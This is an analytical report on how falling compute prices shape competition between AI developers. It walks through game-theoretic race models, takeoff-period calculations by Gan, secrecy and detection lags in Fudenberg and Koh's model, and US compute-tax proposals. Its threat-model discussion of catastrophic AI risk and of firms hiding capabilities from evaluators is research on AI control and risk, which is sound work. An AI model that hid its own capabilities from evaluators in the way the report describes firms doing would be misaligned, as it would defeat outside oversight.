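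But the leader slows down only because a disaster would end its own profits. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and the two firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. In between, both are possible. A leader that underestimated the danger, or ignored the harm to everyone else, could keep racing despite a comfortable lead. Even if it paused, its existing systems would remain dangerous until safety caught up.

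The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives only limited support to the idea that leaders become careful. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, leading players tended weakly to avoid Unsafe. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of a lead disappeared or reversed slightly. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, on average. A developer that got ahead by taking risks may therefore keep taking them once it leads.

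A weaker rival can also restrain the leader. Stafford and Trager study bargains in which the leader shares some of its technology and the weaker side agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind, much as countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. If the leader breaks the agreement, the weaker side can resume the race. When near-term AI advances and being first are both valuable enough, the leader will want a deal only if the weaker side is close enough behind. A very large compute discount for the leader could leave the weaker side too far behind to bargain.

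Gan gets a safer result by removing the lead. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In his model, the labs then slow to the pace they would choose together. He acknowledges that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use the findings too. Still, the model shows that competitive pressure can be removed without a monopoly.

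Outside scrutiny might make a dominant developer less dangerous. Anthropic, for example, is giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, access similar to that of its employees. But a company that grants access can also withdraw it, and customers or governments with no good alternative supplier would have less leverage to object. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are less likely to hold back when they can hide new capabilities for longer before deploying them, because a firm that secretly breaks a mutual slowdown can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

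## When cheaper compute enlarges budgets or brings in new developers

Some developers can't buy as much compute as they would like. A start-up that has raised $1 billion can spend only that much, so when the price of compute halves, it can buy twice as much to divide between capability and safety. A lower price may also bring in companies that couldn't afford to compete before.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

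*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.

If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for them, but they race anyway. In a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as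 well take part and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety, according to UChicago Harris, because developers can do more safety work alongside their capability work.

The publisher generally limits the full text of the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues to subscribers, but the free abstract and the university's summary describe the results in words. The equations below therefore come from a much simpler model built for this report, which produces the same pattern. The published model may differ from it in important ways.

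### A simple version of the race

Suppose n firms have equal budgets, and each puts a share a of its budget into speed and the rest into safety. A firm reaches AGI at a rate of a · R per year, where R stands for how much research its budget buys. If it gets there first, the probability of disaster is a, so a firm that puts 30 per cent into speed builds a system with a 30 per cent risk. As in the compute model, winning is worth 1 and a disaster costs every firm d. Firms discount the future at a rate of ρ per year. If they all choose the same share, each one's expected payoff is

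u = a · (1 − a − nda) / (na + ρ/R).

A firm can't gain by changing its own share when

a = (1 − u) / (2 + 2d).

A firm that speeds up makes the race more likely to end now, and if the race ends, the firm loses u, the value it expects from the race continuing. Firms therefore put more into speed when u is lower. If u is negative, a firm has a reason to hurry because ending the race spares it a loss.

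Larger budgets bring the outcome closer, so firms discount it less. A good outcome becomes more valuable today, and a bad one more costly. If u is positive, it rises, and firms shift towards safety. If u is negative, it falls further, and they shift towards speed. The dividing line is u = 0, which gives a critical number of firms of

n = 2 + 1/d.

When d is 1, the critical number is three. The table shows the effect of a fourfold price cut in this case. It assumes that firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year and that, at the old price, a firm spending its whole budget on speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI.

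| Firms | Risk of disaster when AGI arrives | Average wait for AGI | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% → 22.4% | 21 → 5.6 years | 0.05 → 0.11 |
| 3 | 25.0% → 25.0% | 13 → 3.3 years | 0 → 0 |
| 6 | 27.4% → 28.7% | 6.1 → 1.5 years | −0.09 → −0.15 |

The changes in risk are small, but the wait for AGI falls by roughly three quarters in every row. The model leaves out any danger from having too little time to prepare, so that danger would be on top of these risk estimates.

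The row with six firms also shows why no firm quits, even though each expects to lose 0.09 at the old price. A firm that quit while the other five carried on as before would expect to lose 0.16, because it would face nearly the same danger with no chance of winning the prize.

Some AI executives have described a similar bind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A firm can expect to gain from a race and still prefer a slower one, so their answers don't prove that either company expects to lose from AGI.

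### Mergers, promises and public projects

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. In the simple model, if the two firms with the larger budgets each split into three equal parts, total resources stay the same, but the industry puts 24 per cent more into speed and the risk of disaster rises from 22.4 to 27.7 per cent. Merging the six firms back into two would reverse this, and a single firm with all the resources would accept a risk of 15.5 per cent. That risk is still high because the monopolist is impatient and ignores the harm to everyone else. Consolidation also concentrates power, a danger the model does not include.

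A firm could instead promise to go more slowly. UChicago Harris reports that if the promise is credible, competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. But they may not slow down by much. If one of the two firms in the example cuts its speed share from 22.4 to 15 per cent, the other does best by cutting its own only to 20.9 per cent. Gan also finds that rivals slow down by less than a restrained lab does, and that their response depends on how the prize works.

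UChicago Harris also describes a government-sponsored project that would put safety before speed. It could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. In the simple model, adding a public project that has the same budget as each of the two firms but spends only 10 per cent of it on speed lowers the overall risk of disaster from 22.4 to 20.8 per cent. But the private firms become slightly less careful, because the public project might win the prize before they do. They become more careful only if a public success would be worth at least 23 per cent of the prize to each of them, for example because they could use the resulting technology.

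A cautious project also helps less in a crowded race, where it seldom wins. With six private firms, it lowers the risk only from 28.7 to 27.6 per cent.

### Why the number of firms doesn't decide the answer when developers buy compute

In the compute model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β, regardless of the number of developers. Giving developers in this model a fixed budget, so that they can't save money they don't need, hardly changes the result. The fixed budget therefore explains little of the difference.

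In the earlier example with two developers, θ at 2 and a price cut to a quarter, aggregate safety fell from 0.926 to 0.905 when the developers could choose how much to spend. If they must keep their total spending unchanged but can still change the split between safety and performance, it falls to 0.903.

The condition also stays the same for any number of identical developers. With independent risks, n developers on fixed budgets choose their split so that

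Xₛ/Xₚ = α(1/n + d) / (β · [(1 + s)(n − 1)/n² − θ(1/n + d)]).

Cheaper compute makes systems less safe when θ is greater than α/β. With θ this high, doing more of both kinds of work at the old split lowers safety. The systems could become safer only if developers raised their safety share, but, as before, developers choose a smaller share when their systems are safer. The same reasoning in reverse shows that safety rises when θ is less than α/β.

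The two models differ in how they treat time. In the compute model everything happens at once, so a developer can't bring the prize or the disaster forward. In the simple race, larger budgets change the risk only because firms care when AGI arrives. If firms didn't discount the future (ρ = 0), the size of their budgets wouldn't affect the split or the risk, however many firms there were.

The simple race also assumes that risk depends only on how a firm divides its resources, so a firm that doubles both kinds of work is as safe as before. This corresponds to θ = α/β. If θ were higher, larger budgets would make each system more dangerous at any given split, and this could outweigh the extra care that two firms take. Whether a price fall is safe therefore depends on how quickly safety gets harder, as well as on the number of competitors.

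A fixed budget poorly describes the largest developers, because their spending rose much faster than compute prices fell between 2023 and 2025. It probably fits smaller companies better, along with university groups and public laboratories whose grants are set years in advance.

### How cheaper capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can reach levels nobody has reached before.

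Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite two trends that account for most of this roughly 200-fold fall. The compute needed to train image classifiers to a given level of performance halved about every nine months, a 40-fold saving over four years. The performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, a further fourfold saving. Together these trends would cut the cost 160-fold, to about $6.

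A student with $5 could therefore do in 2021 what had cost $1,000 in 2017. A laboratory that still had $1,000 could do what would have cost about $200,000 in 2017, so it stayed ahead of the student even though cheaper training helped both.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long a smaller group takes to catch up with what a leader can do today:

lag in years = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost).

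A 200-fold fall in costs over four years averages 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's budget trails by 1.7 years, and a group with a thousandth of it trails by 5.2 years. If costs only halved each year, the lags would be 3.3 and 10 years. These estimates apply if budgets stay constant and everyone can use the same improvements, as Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic case.

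The cost of training language models provides one rough check. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on cloud compute to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By the formula, a group with a tenth of OpenAI's budget would therefore be two years behind. However, Mosaic sells training services, so it had a reason to advertise a low figure.

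Heim and Pilz (*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*) call the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others a "critical period" for preparing defences. A faster fall in costs shortens this period. It also lets the leader reach the next dangerous capability sooner, perhaps before society has adapted to the last one.

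### Followers and new rivals

The access effect adds competitors to the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe only if cheaper compute brings in companies that could plausibly win. A company that can cheaply build a copy of last year's best model isn't close to building AGI first, so it gives the leaders no reason to hurry.

Followers can still do damage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if the leaders recognise that a type of model is uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, the ability to build one keeps spreading. If 20 small developers each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one did. Extra safety work at the leading companies wouldn't reduce that risk unless the small developers used the results.

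The leaders' better models could help with defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do, and large companies can run more copies of them. But a lead doesn't always help defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Leaders that slow down to work on safety also let followers get closer, and a defence that relies on better models then becomes less effective.

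A fall in the price of compute can raise the risk of disaster if it brings in new rivals. In the simple race, quadrupling the research budgets of two firms lowers the risk from 23.9 to 22.4 per cent. If the price fall also brings in four more firms with equal budgets, the risk rises to 28.7 per cent instead. The industry has then moved from the few-firm case, where extra resources reduce the risk, to the many-firm case, where further price cuts increase it.

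Entry by new developers also matters in the compute model. The next table shows the model's solution with a third developer identical to the first two, using the same invented values as before.

| | Two developers, full price | Two developers, quarter price | Three developers, quarter price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer can cause a disaster, θ = 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Any developer can cause a disaster, θ = 2 | 0.926 | 0.905 | 0.864 |
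| Only the winner can, θ = 0.5 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |
| Only the winner can, θ = 2 | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.928 |

If any developer can cause a disaster, adding a third developer does more harm than the price cut when θ is 2, and more than cancels the price cut's benefit when θ is 0.5. The harm comes mostly from having one more system that could fail. If only the winner's system is dangerous, the third developer does less harm, and when θ is 0.5 cheaper compute still improves safety even with the third developer included.

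New rivals could also make it harder to stop a race by mutual agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that develop at full speed until they decide to stop for good. If each can immediately see the other stop, competition can't push them past a certain level of technology, and the argument extends to more than two firms. But if a firm suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, both keep going until a disaster occurs. More firms would probably make it harder to trust that every rival will stop. If each rival has an independent 95 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of them are willing is 95 per cent with one rival and 77 per cent with five.

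### What keeps newcomers out

Cheaper compute doesn't necessarily make entry more attractive, because it also strengthens the companies already in the race. In the compute model with θ at 2, a third developer gains 0.19 of the prize by entering rather than staying out when compute is at full price, and 0.18 when it is at a quarter of that price. The gain falls slightly because the race becomes more dangerous, which outweighs the newcomer's savings on compute.

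Cheaper compute is more likely to bring in new developers if a company needs some minimum amount of compute to compete at all. Suppose this minimum costs a quarter of the prize at the old price. A newcomer would then lose money by entering. If compute falls to a quarter of its old price, the minimum costs about 6 per cent of the prize, and entering becomes worthwhile.

But the minimum rises as the leaders spend more. Pilz and colleagues note that large investors have increased their compute spending significantly faster than others, and that these investors' researchers may develop better chips and algorithms and keep them private. OpenAI's compute budget is roughly tripling to $50 billion in 2026. By the formula above, the lag of a company that stayed at $1 billion would grow from 2.1 to 3 years, even if the cost of any given capability kept falling 3.8-fold a year. These budgets cover far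 more than training, so the growth in the lag matters more than its exact length. Cheaper compute can therefore make old capabilities available to more people while fewer companies can afford to compete at the frontier.

The largest developers seem to be much closer to one another. Epoch AI's estimates put OpenAI's compute at less than three times SpaceXAI's, the widest gap among the five largest. By the same formula, that gap corresponds to a lead of about nine months. This is only a rough guide to how far apart their models are, because the formula ignores differences in staff, data and methods, and uses a rate of progress taken from image classifiers. But it suggests that several companies are close enough to put pressure on one another even without new entrants.

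Other changes can let followers catch up. If better models stop being more useful for a task, as happened with recognizing handwritten digits, leaders gain little from further spending while followers keep improving. If a leader publishes a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with enough compute to run the model has its capabilities without paying to train it. Heim and Pilz conclude that it is "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve.

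Leaders may also keep their customers after losing their technical lead, for example by building AI into products that people already use. In markets such as financial trading, even a slightly better model can earn much more than its closest competitor. Both advantages discourage newcomers, but the large reward for a slightly better model also gives closely matched companies a strong reason to race.

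## When cheaper compute leaves less time for safety research

The compute model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager has only one period, so it can't show whether cheaper compute leaves safety researchers less time to prepare for more capable systems, a worry people had long before anyone modelled it.

### The argument from faster hardware

In a 2008 book chapter, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that more computing power makes powerful AI easier to build, but doesn't obviously make it easier to build safely. With enough hardware, developers can get results by brute force, without understanding why their systems work. In a 2013 post, he asked whether slower economic growth might improve the chances of safe AI. He suggested that safety work depends more on long series of insights that build on each other, whereas capability work is easier to split among many people and machines. If so,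 extra money and hardware speed up capability more than safety.

Nick Bostrom made a similar case in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought faster hardware progress would bring powerful AI sooner, leave less time to work out how to control it, and favour methods of building it that need less understanding. He also saw an advantage in speed, because a safe superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, and getting it sooner would shorten people's exposure to them.

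The usual objection to a delay is that it can make the eventual change more abrupt. If developers stop improving their models while factories keep making chips, they can restart with far more compute than before. This unused capacity is often called a compute overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that chips left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

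But cheap chips can create an overhang without any agreement. If progress is waiting on a software idea, years of falling prices let whoever finds it run it on a huge scale at once.

### Gan's takeoff model

Gan's papers of November 2026 share a model of a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period at a rate of

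φ(F) · (xK)^½,

where K is a developer's total compute and x is the share it uses for capability research. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period, because better models help with research. Compute doubles every six months, which is about how fast the compute used to train machine-learning models has grown since the early 2010s.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. For any given level of capability and pace of progress, the hazard is proportional to e^(−S). If a developer uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety, S grows by about 0.086 a month. A year of this work cuts every later hazard to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

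Gan notes that the growth of safety knowledge (S) depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. A developer that keeps this share at 5 per cent has eight times as much safety compute after 18 months, but it learns about safety no faster than at the start. So safety knowledge grows with calendar time, much as Yudkowsky's argument suggests, while capability research speeds up.

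Most of the numbers are assumptions or come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Capability takes about 15 months to get halfway, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

### Faster compute growth, less safety knowledge

Reaching the end of the takeoff period takes a fixed amount of research. If compute never grew, a developer would need 31.65 months to do it at its starting level of compute. If compute doubles every D months, the square root means that research capacity doubles every 2D months, and the time to completion, T, solves

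(e^(γT) − 1) / γ = 31.65, with γ = ln 2 / (2D).

This rearranges Gan's arrival equation. The table solves it for different growth rates, with the same starting compute, a research share of 50 per cent and a safety share of 5 per cent. Only the 18-month figure appears in the paper.

| Compute doubles every | Months to completion | Safety knowledge at completion | Hazard left after safety knowledge |
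|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13.3 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 6 months | 18.0 | 1.55 | 21% |
| 12 months | 22.5 | 1.94 | 14% |
| No growth | 31.7 | 2.73 | 7% |

The last column shows the final system's hazard as a fraction of what it would be with no safety knowledge. This fraction is almost five times as high when compute doubles every three months as when compute doesn't grow.

Falling prices cause only part of the growth in compute. If the 49 per cent yearly gain in chip performance per dollar stopped and spending kept growing as before, compute in Gan's scenario would double every 8.4 months instead of every six. The takeoff period would then last 20.3 months, giving safety researchers a little over two more months than they have with falling prices. Halving the price once, at the start of the period, would shorten the takeoff period to 14.4 months if the developer's spending and the later growth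 of compute stayed the same.

Compute growth also weakens attempts to slow down. In Gan's scenario, a developer that halves its research share finishes 4.1 months late. Without compute growth, the delay would be 7.5 months, because the developer wouldn't have more chips by the later stages.

### Less time also means less exposure

Total risk can fall even if safety researchers have less time. Gan separates state hazard from step hazard, a distinction that goes back to Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in the world, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from building a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. A slower takeoff reduces both hazards by giving safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous system.

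Extra time helps more at some stages of a takeoff than at others. In one of Gan's calculations, the developer pauses, continues its usual safety research, and then resumes at the pace it would have had without the pause. A one-month pause at the start reduces the cumulative hazard of 1.39 by about 0.12. A pause from month 15.9 onward increases the hazard, because the current system is already very dangerous and little of the takeoff remains in which new safety knowledge can reduce the risk.

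With Gan's hazards, which are half state and half step, faster compute growth still makes catastrophe more likely. The probability is 79 per cent if compute doubles every three months, 75 per cent if it doubles every six months, 71 per cent if it doubles every twelve months and 63 per cent if it doesn't grow. The probability of catastrophe varies much less than the remaining hazard does, because the slower paths involve longer exposure.

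### If safety research speeds up too

The race model assumes that safety learning doesn't scale with total compute, which Gan lists as one of the model's limitations. This assumption matters a lot here because AI agents can now turn compute directly into safety research, at least on problems with a good automatic test.

In the main scenario, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated compute; it might come from studying systems already in use, for example. The other half depends on the square root of the safety share. A natural change is to use the square root of the amount of safety compute instead, which a more general formula in one of Gan's appendices allows. A bolder assumption is that all safety learning grows with the square root of compute, as research capacity does. The next table gives the probability of catastrophe in each case. The hazards in each column are set to give a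 probability of 75 per cent when compute doubles every six months, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Compute doubles every | No learning scales with compute | Half of it does | All of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| 6 months | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 71% | 76% | 81% |
| No growth | 63% | 79% | 91% |

Faster compute growth makes catastrophe slightly less likely when half of the learning scales with compute, and much less likely when all of it does. In the latter case, safety and capability research speed up together, so a developer reaches each capability level with the same safety knowledge however fast compute grows, but spends less time exposed to each dangerous system. The last column also applies if safety research achieves nothing, because then too faster growth changes only the exposure time. In this scenario, faster growth makes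 catastrophe more likely once more than about 60 per cent of the initial learning depends on calendar time alone.

The result also depends on how the danger is split between the two hazards. If all of it came from steps, a shorter takeoff would not help by reducing exposure. The probability of catastrophe would then be about 80 per cent with a three-month doubling time and about 60 per cent with no growth, even if half of the learning scaled with compute.

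The old argument against fast hardware therefore depends on two things nobody has measured. One is how much safety research must happen in sequence, at a speed extra chips can't change. The other is whether the danger comes mostly from having powerful systems around or from building new ones. Yudkowsky's claim about long chains of insight is only about the first.

### How much progress a delay stores up

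The same model illustrates the overhang reply. Suppose a developer pauses capability research for the first 12 months while its compute keeps growing. It restarts with four times as much compute, so the rest of the takeoff takes 11.2 months instead of 18. It finishes 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause, because faster progress after the restart cancels more than half of the 12-month delay.

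Gan finds that such a pause can still reduce risk, even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. The system the developer keeps during the pause isn't very dangerous, and the extra compute then moves it quickly through the more dangerous capability levels. The pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. After month 12.8, such a pause raises the risk instead.

The result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so taking the same steps twice as fast doesn't make each one more dangerous. If rushing does make each step more dangerous, the catch-up after a pause could do more harm than the pause does good. The overhang worry is really about this possibility, which Gan's model leaves out.

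How long a temporary limit on compute delays the takeoff depends mostly on what happens to chip production during the limit. Suppose compute stays at its starting level for a year while research continues. If chip makers have been stockpiling and compute then jumps to where it would have been, the takeoff ends at 19.8 months, less than two months late. If there is no stockpile and compute resumes growing from the lower level, the takeoff ends at 25.1 months, about seven months late.

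A developer can use stored-up compute for safety instead of catching up. Gan calculates that after a year's pause, the developer can follow its original path exactly with 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50 per cent, and put the rest into safety. In one such plan, the developer uses all its compute for safety research during the pause and all the spare compute for safety afterwards. The probability of catastrophe drops to 2 per cent if safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, and to 8 per cent if it is only 69 per cent as productive. Under this plan, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the developer's services over five years and get nothing for the first 30 months.

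Plans like this depend on early safety knowledge still applying to later systems. If half of that knowledge is lost over the takeoff period, and the productivity of safety research triples as systems improve, the best time for a one-year pause is month 9.2 rather than the start. Moving the research compute into safety during that pause lowers the probability of catastrophe to 27 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of pause at the start in the main scenario.

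### Why racing developers don't take the time

A developer in a race has little reason to leave its extra compute unused. Gan finds that the takeoff takes 18 months when three labs compete, and 69 months when one rule sets every lab's research share to maximise their joint payoff. The rule cuts the research share from 50 to 0.06 per cent and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent.

The 18 months is an input that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan then sets how strongly the market rewards arriving early so that racing labs pick the matching 50 per cent share. Only the 69 months is a result of the model, and it also depends on the assumed hazards. A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a complete halt, which may be impossible if developers elsewhere don't stop. If the rule can delay completion by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls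 only to 47 per cent.

The gap arises because labs value time differently when they act alone. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, partly because a month's delay gives its rivals a better chance of winning. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The industry then gets 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring.

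Racing labs may also respond to a shorter takeoff by racing harder. Gan varies the length of the full-speed takeoff while keeping the market's reward for an early arrival the same. The labs choose a research share of 33 per cent when the takeoff lasts 36 months, 50 per cent at 18 months and 95 per cent, the highest possible, at 12 months. The takeoff shortens in that exercise because research gets faster, while compute growth stays the same, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But the calculations above hold the research share at 50 per cent, so they may understate how much time developers lose when compute grows faster.

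### A safety threshold that moves at its own speed

Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms in which a safety threshold rises at a constant speed, g, whatever the firms do. This speed is between 0 and the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

Suppose the hazard has the same value, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises the logarithm of its profit by a, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by b, which is smaller than a. Two firms level with each other at the threshold can either race at speed 1 or keep pace with the threshold at speed g. If both slow to g, each loses (1 − g)(a − b) in profit growth and avoids the hazard. A leader that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)a, because its rival keeps advancing. In the model, both firms race if λ is below (1 − g)(a − b) and both keep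 pace with the threshold if λ is above (1 − g)a. Between these values, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down on its own. When λ doesn't depend on how far ahead of safety the firms are, faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, so restraint becomes possible at lower levels of risk.

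Compute has no price in this model. One way to add one is to treat cheaper compute as a higher top speed, though Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss this interpretation. If the top speed is v, the cutoffs become (v − g)(a − b) and (v − g)a. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values of 2 for a and 1 for b, with a hazard of 1.2.

| | Top speed | Safety speed | Cutoffs | Outcome when λ = 1.2 |
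|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Pacing only |
| Cheaper compute speeds up capability | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 and 3 | Racing only |
| Cheaper compute doubles both speeds | 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | Either |

When the top speed doubles, firms that would have restrained themselves no longer can. Doubling the speed of safety as well only partly reverses this, because the distance a firm gives up by slowing down is still twice what it was, while the hazard it avoids each year is unchanged. To restore the original cutoffs, safety would have to move at 1.5, three times its old speed.

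The table is simple only because the hazard is constant. Fudenberg and Koh set the top speed to 1, so a higher speed has to be represented in their model by a shorter unit of time. In the new unit, safety moves more slowly and the hazard is lower, and both favour racing. But firms also discount the future less per unit of time, which favours pacing when the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold. In that case, the size of the shift also depends on the discount rate.

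### Secret progress

Joint restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. In the version of the model that allows this, a firm's new capability stays hidden and earns nothing until the firm deploys the system after a fixed lag. If the hazard is high enough, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is. In the middle range, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough, and at low hazards they can't sustain it at all.

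Faster development makes secrecy more damaging, because a firm can get further before anyone notices. With a constant hazard of 0.75, a safety speed of 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and the same profit values as before, pacing can withstand a detection lag of up to 0.27 units of time when the top speed is 1. If the top speed rises to 1.2, the longest tolerable lag drops to 0.03. The exact numbers mean little, but the example shows that a modest increase in speed could undermine an agreement that had worked until then.

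Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal research. If cheaper compute raises the top speed, those evaluators would have to report what they see sooner.

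## Policies that make compute dearer: taxes and export controls

A government that thinks cheap compute is dangerous can try to raise its price by taxing compute for every developer or by stopping chip makers from selling to developers in a rival country. In the compute model, a higher price for everyone improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, and otherwise does harm. American politicians proposed several AI taxes in 2026, mostly to raise money or to help workers and communities, so the proposed rates have little to do with the risk of disaster.

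### Four taxes from the summer of 2026

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists levies on things as varied as data-centre water and robotaxis. Those closest to a compute tax differ mainly in what they tax.

Virginia, the world's largest hub for data centres, approved a budget with a temporary surtax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centres use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026). The budget also kept their sales tax exemption until 2035. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a similar federal bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, which would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity.

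Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators at a "low single-digit rate" (quoted in Michel, 2026). According to the Tax Foundation, it would exempt small data centres, as well as those built before 2024 unless they belong to the largest companies.

Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax AI companies on the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is worth more. In a Q&A excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said the revenue measure is meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. PolicyRisk gives the starting rates as 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for transactions, and both would rise with unemployment.

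### What a small tax would do

The Salinas tax would hardly change the price of compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. It would use about 73 million kilowatt-hours a month and owe $730,000 in tax, less than 0.4 per cent of its revenue.

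If Wyden's rate were 3 per cent, the same data centre would owe about $6 million a month. Who bears that cost depends on how scarce chips are. When every chip has a buyer, operators already charge as much as they can, so the tax comes mostly out of their profits and developers keep paying the same price. Later, operators may build fewer data centres, which raises the price of renting chips. Michel objects that a tax on revenue can exceed a company's profit. At a profit margin of 2 per cent, for example, a 3 per cent tax is one and a half times the profit, so the operator has to raise prices or close.

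The table assumes that developers bear the whole tax. It uses the compute model with two identical developers, independent risks and the same invented values as before.

| Rise in compute price | Change in compute bought, θ = 2 | Chance of disaster, θ = 2 | Chance of disaster, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.40% | 26.9% |
| 3% | −2.7% | 7.35% | 27.0% |
| 100% | −47% | 6.4% | 29.3% |
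| 300% | −72% | 5.4% | 31.9% |

A 3 per cent tax makes almost no difference either way. The rental price of a B300 rose by 70 per cent in the year to October 2026, and buyers still spent more on chips. A tax would have to be many times larger than any in these bills to reduce the risk noticeably, and a tax that large would do noticeable harm if θ were low.

Governments could also raise the price of compute by ending tax breaks. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing typical state incentives would cost a 100-megawatt data centre $338 million over its life, about 3 per cent of the centre's value.

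### A tax on sales

Casar's tax instead applies to what a developer sells, so tokens that the developer's own researchers use seem to escape it. In the compute model, the tax therefore looks more like a smaller prize than a higher price for compute.

If a tax on sales took 3 per cent of the prize, the chance of disaster with θ at 2 would fall from 7.40 to 7.27 per cent, almost three times the effect of a 3 per cent rise in the compute price. With θ at 0.5 it would fall by about 0.1 percentage points, whereas the compute tax would raise it by about as much. The sales tax shrinks the prize but not the cost of a disaster, so developers have less reason to take risks. Because it lowers the risk in both cases, it is attractive to someone who doesn't know θ. But the benefit is tiny, and two examples with invented numbers can't establish a general rule.

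*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a flat token tax is poorly targeted, because catastrophic risks come mostly from more capable models rather than wider use of existing ones. In the model, though, developers build capable systems because they expect to sell them, so a tax on sales also weakens the incentive to build them. The objection is stronger for a developer that wants powerful AI for its own use.

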